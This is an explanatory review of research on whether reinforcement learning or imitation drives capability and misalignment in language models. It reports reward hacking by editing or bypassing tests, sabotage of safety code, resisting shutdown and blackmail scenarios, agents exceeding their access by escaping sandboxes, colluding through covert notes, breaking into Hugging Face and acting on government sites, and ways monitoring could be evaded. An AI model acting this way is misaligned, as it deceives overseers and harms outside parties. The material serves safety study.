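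*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with more than 2,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They used a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained, so the policy could end up far from where it began, as with repeated rounds of cautious RL. On some mathematics tests they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. On other tasks the RL-trained model succeeded where the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts, and they concluded that RL can discover entirely new solution paths. Byrnes notes that the graphs stop at 256 attempts, which is too few to show that the starting model could never succeed.

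### Twenty steps in a row

Byrnes explains how a model could go from always failing to often succeeding without learning a new path. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises the figure to 95 per cent per step, the model succeeds in $0.95^{20} \approx 36$ per cent of attempts, using only steps that the base model already took some of the time.

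| Steps in the task | Success per attempt at 10% per step | Chance of any success in 1,000 such attempts | Success per attempt at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 74% |
| 20 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | practically zero | 36% |

The same change in the model therefore produces results like Yue's on short problems and like those in *ProRL* on long ones. Whether it counts as a new capability depends partly on how the term is defined, but for safety, what the model can do in practice matters more. A model that completes a 20-step break-in to a computer network one time in three is dangerous even if the base model could already do each step occasionally.

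A model rewarded only for finishing the 20-step task would never receive the reward, like the robot on the mountain. It would first have to practise on shorter tasks that use the same steps, such as the three-step one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

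Byrnes thinks imitation still deserves most of the credit, and measures it by how far each stage raises the probability of success. If pretraining raises it from 1 in $10^{100}$ to 1 in 1,000, that is a gain of

$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits},$$

while going from 1 in 1,000 to 90 per cent adds only about 10. In the 20-step task, RL adds about 65 bits, but a network producing random tokens would be far less likely to complete 20 steps than one, so pretraining's contribution grows as well. This is a reasonable way to measure how hard something was to find. It says less about practical importance, because the last 10 bits make the difference between a model that almost always fails and one that people can use.

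### What changes inside the model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training in base models. They compared nine base models with versions that had learned to reason at length, four through RL, four by imitating a stronger model and one through both. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they then looked for a direction they could add to the base model's internal activity to make it reason in that way.

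The last step combined the two models, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's internal activity determined which kind of reasoning to add. If the trained model had mainly learned when to use abilities the base model already had, this hybrid should perform almost as well as the trained model.

The hybrid recovered about 76 per cent of the RL-trained models' improvement over the base model, although the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. It recovered 11 per cent of the improvement for models that had learned by imitation. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1 per cent, its RL-trained version 95.8 and the hybrid 81.8. The hybrid for a distilled model of the same size scored 66.4. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random removed most of the benefit.

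Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use the reasoning it already has. Byrnes treats this as a good default picture. The conclusion fits the smaller models best. For the two largest RL-trained models, on the two harder sets of problems, the hybrid recovered only 49 to 60 per cent of the improvement, leaving much of it unexplained. Learning when to use existing reasoning can also make a model much more capable, as a chess player who already knows the legal moves improves mostly by learning which one to play.

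Another approach is to count the parameters that RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. RL left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters effectively unchanged, including 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whereas SFT left 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training while updating only the parameters that RL had changed, and got almost exactly the same model.

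This seems to support the view that RL makes small adjustments, but the cause may have little to do with reward. SFT on a model's own successful attempts also changed few parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Some parameters may have changed too little to register, because the models store each number to only two or three significant digits. Fourteen per cent of R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters is still more than 90 billion, and the changes were spread across nearly all parts of the network. Millidge points out that a small change in a large model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour.

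### Reinforcement learning at the scale of 2026

Most of these experiments used small models and fairly short RL runs on problems with a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggested that a model might learn something new from more training, or from tasks in which it acts and sees the results over many turns. Developers have since moved toward both longer training and tasks of this kind. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts for each update in their training runs. At that rate, the 100 million attempts in Beam's RL run would allow nearly 100,000 updates, and many of Beam's tasks involved tools.

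*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analyst firm SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came entirely from RL and other post-training. SemiAnalysis is an outsider describing unpublished methods, but Cursor describes something similar for its own products. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* started from the same open model as Composer 2, and the company attributes the improvement to more training, harder RL tasks and new learning methods. Byrnes could accept all of this, because pretraining can supply most of what a model knows even if RL accounts for most of the change from one year's model to the next.

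It is harder to say whether the 2025 findings still hold. One reader asked Byrnes whether anyone had given a leading 2026 base model a thousand attempts at current software or mathematics problems. Outsiders usually can't run this test, because companies rarely release the base models behind their best products. Byrnes warns against relying too much on the 2025 papers.

Byrnes offers new mathematical results as a substitute test. AlphaZero gained more knowledge of chess and Go in days than people had in centuries, so RL can in principle produce a large body of new knowledge. Byrnes doesn't think language models are doing this yet. When a model produced a new result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, mathematicians could follow the argument using concepts they already had. That is evidence against the model having invented a wholly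 new mathematics, but most human discoveries can also be followed using existing concepts. It also doesn't show how much RL contributed to finding the argument.

### How little information a goal needs

One commenter thought Byrnes was counting the wrong thing, because most of the information in a language model is knowledge, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and almost none of it matters for safety. Safety depends on how the model reasons and what it is disposed to pursue, which may take very little information to specify. The commenter observed that a complete RL training program fits in about 500 lines of code. Goals can take even less, since a chess program that plays to win can differ from one that plays to lose by a single minus sign.

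Beam's RL supplied at most an estimated hundred million bits, a tiny fraction of what pretraining supplied. That is still about 12 megabytes, as much as the text of a dozen long novels. Most of it surely went to skills, but it is far more than anyone would need to describe a set of goals.

Byrnes largely agreed, but said pretraining shapes goals too. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and if the model has tools, that human aim can guide its actions. He thinks RLVR gradually dilutes the decency that models pick up from imitation. The commenter replied that we have no good bound on how fast that happens. After RL, a model might be basically human or basically ruthless, with some habits of the other kind, and we can't work out which from the share of information that came from RL.

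Byrnes said he couldn't derive a limit from first principles either, and that the evidence would have to come from how models behave. His conclusion also worries him, because if language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, and a comparatively small amount of RL has already made some of them noticeably more ruthless, then models with much more RL could be considerably worse.

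## What experiments show about misbehaviour after each kind of training

The most direct comparison is *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025), which tests whether models trained by RL on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o1, are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models whose only RL was RLHF. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, consists of tasks in which a model could copy itself, resist shutdown or hide what it was doing. In one case, a model given the task of making money began trying to replicate itself. Overall, the models trained on outcomes did such things more often.

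The result fits Byrnes's expectations, but it can't show that RL was the cause. A company's reasoning model usually differs from its chat models in ability, safety training and how much it writes before answering. Ability alone could produce a large gap. Suppose one model works out a power-seeking plan in 80 per cent of tasks and another does so in 40 per cent, and each adopts half of the plans it works out. Their scores would be 40 and 20 per cent, although both are equally inclined to adopt such plans. All the models had also been through some RL, so the comparison was between two uses of RL, with no group trained only by imitation.

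Experiments that train copies of one model in different ways avoid most of these problems. They usually measure misalignment, which here means behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging oversight or helping someone do serious harm.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model and taught it several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by describing the cheats in the prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the cheats worked on them. One cheat was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to have passed.

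The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers had it work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, in about half of its answers it reasoned about harmful aims and then hid them. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad misbehaviour. A later round of ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools.

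Preventing the cheating stopped the broader misbehaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the cheats were the same with and without permission, so the broader misbehaviour must have depended on what cheating meant in context. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its developers' wishes becomes more like the dishonest characters in its pretraining text, while one that cheats with permission is just following instructions.

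Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found both effects in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and a prompt that hinted at two cheats. The models that learned to cheat were cheating in nearly every attempt after just 24 updates. The researchers then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Eight were ratings of staged conversations, and two were scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain more influence.

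In five training runs, models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise, and models that cheated with permission scored about the same as those that didn't cheat. All of these runs used the same algorithm on nearly the same problems, but in this experiment RL caused broad misalignment only when it rewarded cheating that the model had no permission to do.

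Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission before RL, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the same RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any run without the documents. A model's stated opinions before RL may therefore be of little use in predicting how RL will change it.

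Other attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have been less successful. One group got four open models to cheat with most settings, but broad misalignment appeared only in some runs. Jose and Stastny note that this group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Misalignment was so rare overall that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

Another team trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. But the team found essentially no increase in misalignment on the same six kinds of test that Anthropic had used. The team then added a prompt saying that cheating was a sign of a broken and unsafe model. They expected this to increase misalignment, but it made almost no difference.

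Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they weren't immune. Anthropic's hints and documents may have presented the cheats as a single trait with a bad reputation, while the varied tasks may have taught separate tricks. The team also accepts that it may not have trained the models long enough. One researcher commented that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way went unpublished because they failed. If that is right, the published studies exaggerate how easily reward hacking leads to broad misalignment.

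### Models that recognise a test

RL may also make misbehaviour harder to measure. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, describes an experimental RL run. During the run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be taking part in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The paper also reports that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test than when they didn't.

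Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in 2 per cent of cases, its measured rate of covert action is 9.8 per cent. If it suspects one in 20.6 per cent of cases, the measured rate falls to 8.1 per cent, although the model's inclinations haven't changed. The distortion would be much greater if a model recognised nearly every test, or recognised tests without mentioning it.

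The run wasn't compared with supervised training, so it can't show that RL raises evaluation awareness more than imitation would. A model could presumably learn the habit from examples of reasoning that mention tests. The same project also trained OpenAI's o3, partly with RL, to reason about written rules against deception. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases, though some of that improvement may have come from o3 recognising the tests.

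### Bad behaviour learned from examples

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in a supervised experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

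*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) highlights the two control experiments in which fine-tuning did not cause broad misalignment. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second closely resembles inoculation prompting. In both, the model learned to produce much the same bad code, but whether it became broadly misaligned depended on whether the context made that code a betrayal of the user or developer.

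Models can learn reward hacking from supervised fine-tuning, without being rewarded for it. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues collected about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the evaluation of small, harmless tasks, such as by filling a poem with the words the grader was counting. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, models also gamed new tasks, preferred less knowledgeable graders and wrote reward functions that gave the models themselves high scores. GPT-4.1 also described fantasies of dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown.

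How far reward hacking spreads from one exploit to others depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes programming problems whose automatic checks have 26 kinds of flaw. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen models used other exploits more often, but only when explicitly told to hack. GPT-OSS models did so with or without that instruction.

Many datasets seem to produce emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 dataset files from research on emergent misalignment and related effects, all formatted for supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work had reported emergent misalignment from 41 of them. The subjects include bad medical and financial advice, mathematics, sport and even taste in art. No comparable collection exists for RL, partly because RL experiments are more expensive.

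Researchers built most of these datasets to be bad, usually by asking a language model to write harmful or incorrect answers, so the many positive results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to go wrong. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for documents written by people that might also cause misalignment. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause it, but training on artificial questions and answers derived from them did. The effect seems to depend on the format of the examples, or on something a model adds when it writes them, as well as on their content.

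*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had found that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of this rapid repair disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

The amount of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models during fine-tuning and found that they mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early could avoid much of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, where the intermediate versions weren't available, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Supervised fine-tuning can produce misaligned models, but these results suggest that developers can often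 avoid this with better data or less training.

### The same misbehaviour by both routes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced emergent misalignment with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, without giving it examples of them. It also became broadly misaligned.

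In the earlier work, most of the bad examples came from language models told to be wrong, so a student might have copied a misaligned teacher in detail. The RL result rules out this explanation, because a reward gives only a number for each answer, which can't convey a teacher's personality. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, probably because the model already has some representation of it.

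"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies a possible cause of GPT-4o's misbehaviour after training on bad data. The study used a second network to break the model's internal activity into simpler features, then looked for those that became more active after the training. The most influential one was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the RL-trained models also wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

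Playing a villainous character learned in pretraining is an easy way for a model to fit a dataset of wrong answers or satisfy a grader that rewards them, and the model takes on the character's other traits as well. In that case, supervised fine-tuning and RL both select something that pretraining had already put into the model. This fits janus's account of base models as simulators of many characters. It is also a reason to doubt that models get their decency from imitation and their vices from RL, since they learned the villainous characters through imitation too.

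These experiments directly rewarded wrong answers, whereas real developers reward them only by accident. An appendix therefore compares two models that learned to cheat on programming tests, one by SFT and one by RL, with similar models that hadn't.

| | GPT-4o, trained by SFT | o3-mini family, trained by RL |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned to cheat | 6,000 invented solutions that altered, skipped or hard-coded tests | A weak grader failed to notice altered tests, and the model came to cheat about 80% of the time |
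| Main test of broad misalignment | 0% | 0% |
| Pretending to have used unavailable tools | Increased | Increased |
| Removing safety checks to improve performance | Increased | Increased |
| Inventing facts about events after its training data ends | Increased | No clear increase |

Both models became more deceptive and more willing to weaken oversight, though neither became thoroughly malicious. The models and the training data differed, so the small difference in the last row doesn't show which method is worse. The other results were similar, which suggests that what a model learns to do matters a great deal, perhaps more than whether it learns from examples or reward.

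The methods did differ when the researchers repeated the bad-advice experiments on versions of both models that hadn't been through safety training. The lack of safety training made little difference to the results of SFT, but RL made these versions substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that RL depends more on the starting model because it can reinforce only what the model already does.

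### How far each method moves a model

A broader comparison supports the idea that RL stays closer to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much existing ability a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared SFT and RL versions that did equally well on the new task. The RL versions scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, whereas the SFT versions scored substantially worse.

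The difference seems to come from whether the model writes its own training text. The researchers tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, one of the cases where SFT and RL overlap. It behaved like full RL, even though it ignores the model's failures. A method that learned from other people's correct answers and another model's wrong ones behaved like SFT. Learning from failures therefore wasn't what protected the old skills.

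Many different policies can solve a task, and the researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient RL with a pass-or-fail reward finds the one closest to the starting model. Closeness is the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$ from the KL penalty, although these runs had no such penalty. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 90 per cent of the time, correctly in a short form 9 per cent of the time, and correctly in a long form 1 per cent of the time. The closest policy that is always right keeps the ratio between the two forms, so it gives short answers 90 per cent of the time and long ones 10 per cent. Its divergence is

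$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.09} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.01} = \log 10 \approx 2.3.$$

SFT on examples that all use the long form produces a policy with a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ but no greater accuracy.

In a small image-recognition experiment, a closely related divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. In the language models it explained 71 per cent. The researchers also calculated the best possible labels for the image task, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. So SFT can cause as little forgetting as RL if the training examples are close enough to what the model already does.

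*RL's Razor* also supports the suspicion that low numerical precision explains why RL seemed to leave most parameters unchanged in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues. Models trained at higher precision performed just as well, but RL had changed parameters throughout the network. The number of changed parameters is therefore a bad measure of how gentle the training was.

Less forgetting is good for safety if the starting model is safe. *Beyond SFT* (2025) similarly finds that RL balances safety and reasoning better than SFT when safety is the new skill. In reasoning models, SFT improved safety inconsistently, depending on the dataset, and often weakened reasoning.

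The tendency to stay close to the starting model preserves old skills, but it doesn't protect against a flawed reward and can favour cheating. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 1 per cent of the time, cheats successfully 4 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always passes the tests keeps the four-to-one ratio of cheating to honest solutions, so it cheats 80 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, while a policy that always solves the task honestly has a divergence of 4.6.

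### Holding the teacher fixed

A 2026 study comes closer to changing only the training method. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning an open model with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers. Students started from the same model before it had become misaligned. They then learned from the teacher on harmless prompts in one of three ways:

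- by SFT on answers the teacher had written
- by matching the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities on those answers
- by on-policy distillation, with the teacher only scoring the student's own answers

The students became misaligned in all three cases. On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did, and about as much as matching the full probabilities, even though its student never saw any text the teacher had written. This confirms the earlier worry that a student trained this way is only as safe as its teacher. When the teacher was well behaved, the same methods could make a misaligned model behave well again.

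On-policy distillation, like RL, trains a model on its own attempts, so the result is evidence against the idea that such training is always less harmful. But the experiment doesn't test learning from outcomes, which is the part of RL that Byrnes worries about. On-policy distillation also gives the student a signal based on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which plain SFT doesn't, and this may explain why more misalignment passed to the student.

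A full test would train two copies of one model to the same level of skill on the same tasks, one by SFT and the other by outcome-based RL, and then compare their behaviour on unrelated tasks. *RL's Razor* did most of this but mostly measured lost abilities rather than misalignment. The experiments with Kimi and GPT-OSS measured misalignment after both methods, but used different training material for SFT and RL. In those experiments, SFT produced the more misaligned models.

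The full test would still simplify current practice, where faults from one training method often carry over to the other. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a small environment for studying how reward hacking is seeded and then amplified. Models can cheat in it by, for example, overriding the checker or relaxing the problem. If the SFT data include a few cheating solutions, a model learns to cheat before RL begins, and RL can then reward it for cheating. The paper advises developers to filter SFT data by whether each solution solves the problem, and to keep the checker in files the model can't change.

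### Behaviour that was in the data and behaviour that wasn't

There is strong evidence that supervised training on examples of bad conduct can produce a misaligned model. Several groups have shown this in models from different companies, using control datasets that differ only in whether the answers are bad. The evidence is weaker on how often this would happen with data that nobody designed to be bad.

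Reading the training data and removing the bad examples may not prevent misalignment, because examples can carry a tendency that isn't visible in any one of them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied artificial records of AI agents at work, written by a language model with instructions to include adversarial actions. The researchers removed the harmful actions and fine-tuned other models on what remained, and those models still became misaligned. The tendency may have been in the choice of words or in the order of the agents' tool use, but the experiment didn't establish which. Askin and colleagues cite a similar failure in a production pipeline, where removing the episodes of reward hacking didn't remove the misalignment those episodes had caused.

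Strong evidence also shows that RL finds exploits nobody demonstrated, at least when the exploits are narrow. It did so in simulated boat races long before language models, and developers now report it in their own products. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi learned to repair software faults. The model was supposed to work out each repair from a bug report, but it sometimes installed a later version of the software, where the fault was already fixed, and read the answer there. The tests passed, so the model received the same reward as for an honest repair. Nobody had to put this trick in the training data, although the model needed pretraining to know that later versions exist and how to install them.

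The evidence that RL alone turns such tricks into broad misalignment is much weaker. MacDiarmid and colleagues and Jose and Stastny told their models about the cheats, and the OpenAI experiments with the clearest broad misalignment deliberately rewarded wrong answers. The o3-mini model that discovered its cheats through RL became more deceptive but passed the main test, while Kimi and GPT-OSS changed very little outside tasks like those they had trained on. All these training runs were short compared with those companies now use, so broader aims could still appear with more training.

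Xiaomi's developers responded to the cheating by adding examples of good conduct before RL and by closing the loopholes in the tasks. They also built a "hack agent" to search each task for further exploits, and kept repairing the tasks until it could find no more. The model in training may eventually find exploits that the hack agent missed.

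## Risks while training is still under way

When Xiaomi's model cheated, it mainly damaged its own training. But an exploit that reaches outside the task can do harm the first time a system tries it, before training can correct the behavior. This risk doesn't depend on the finished system's goals.

During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a network may give a high probability to a command that deletes a company's files, but nothing runs the command. In reinforcement learning with tools, a computer runs the commands the network writes, so even a policy that picked commands at random could delete the files.

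Trial and error is dangerous only if the trials have real consequences. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts also involves trial and error, while offline RL avoids it by learning from recorded attempts. A supervised system's forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, which is called performative prediction, but only once people read them.

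### Safe exploration

Safe exploration is the research problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without doing serious harm along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei wrote with several colleagues before he co-founded Anthropic, lists it among five practical problems for the field. A common formulation gives every step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and looks for the policy that solves

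$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the most expected harm the designer will accept.

Suppose an agent is learning to free up disk space on a company's computers. An attempt has a cost of 1 if it destroys a database and 0 otherwise, and the bound $d$ is 0.001, or one database per 1,000 attempts. The agent doesn't know which methods are that safe. To be 95 per cent confident that a method meets the bound, from its own attempts alone, it would need about 3,000 attempts without a loss. If the method destroys a database once in 100 attempts, the agent will probably discover the risk by destroying one within its first 100 attempts. The finished policy may satisfy the bound even if the company lost a database during training.

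A standard algorithm for this problem has the same weakness. It trains the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjusts $\lambda$ after each batch of attempts:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, the penalty begins to grow only after a batch has exceeded the bound.

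A bound on average harm also allows rare disasters. An accident that causes 1,000 units of harm and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each attempt adds just 0.001 to the expected harm per attempt. In a run of 100 million attempts, like Beam's, it would happen about 100 times.

Designers therefore have to supply some knowledge of danger from another source. They can forbid certain actions, have a person approve risky ones, or start from a policy that imitates careful behaviour. Pretraining helps because a language model can learn from text that destroying a database is a bad idea, without having to try it. Designers can also train the system where mistakes don't matter, such as a physics simulator for a robot or a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) for a language model that runs code. But a sandbox runs on real machines, and a model that finds a flaw in it may be able to get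 out.

### Incidents during training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents evaded restrictions during reinforcement learning (RL). In May and June 2026, the company began RL runs for several research models that it didn't plan to release. For many of the tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they gained both by exploiting weaknesses in its internal systems. On 12 May, one agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents later used such notes to exchange information, including ways to get online.

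OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the later Hugging Face intrusion. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files or evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour. In another case, an agent asked to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Serious unauthorised communication also increased during the run. OpenAI thinks this began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks, and they carried the habit over.

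These runs provide direct evidence that training itself can be hazardous. The agents acted outside their limits during training, and some of what they did became more common because it was rewarded. One OpenAI team noticed part of the activity in late May. But in early July, after agents had caused an internal service to fail, the people leading the response to the security incident didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

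On 20 September, a research model in another training run used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later description of the event. OpenAI says it contained the incident. Five days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most severe event the company had seen, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

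### Incidents in evaluation and in use

The Hugging Face intrusion happened in July, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents reached the internet, searched for solutions to their tasks and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Evaluations measure a model without updating its parameters, so the agents were not learning by trial and error, which is the situation safe exploration deals with.

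The evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI says that most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

This behaviour fits the worry that RL teaches models to chase scores. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate, also described it as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The intrusion shows what an RL-trained agent may do when its task is close to impossible and its containment fails, but without an equally capable model trained only by imitation for comparison, it doesn't show that RL was necessary for this behaviour.

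Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's evaluation environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. All four cases happened during evaluations, with the models intentionally running without their cyber safeguards.

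Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after it saw evidence that it was on the live internet. A model trained with RL in sandboxes may well expect to be in another one, though this is only a guess about the cause. If the guess is right, sandboxing, the usual way to make exploration safe, could make a model less careful outside the sandbox.

Other problems appeared when people used models for ordinary work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI also reviewed cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, an agent found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's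 site and posted it elsewhere online. AsiaOne doesn't report whether these agents were in training, under evaluation or in use.

### The pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and had used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI's reasons included the intrusion and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

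Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), even though the incidents it had disclosed all happened during evaluations. It also paused some cyber evaluations. By the end of August it had resumed most of its RL training, but not in every high-risk environment.

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This time it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says they found no route that agents could trivially have used while hiding from its monitors. After making repairs, it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier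 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training now takes place without internet access.

The repairs may have missed some weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

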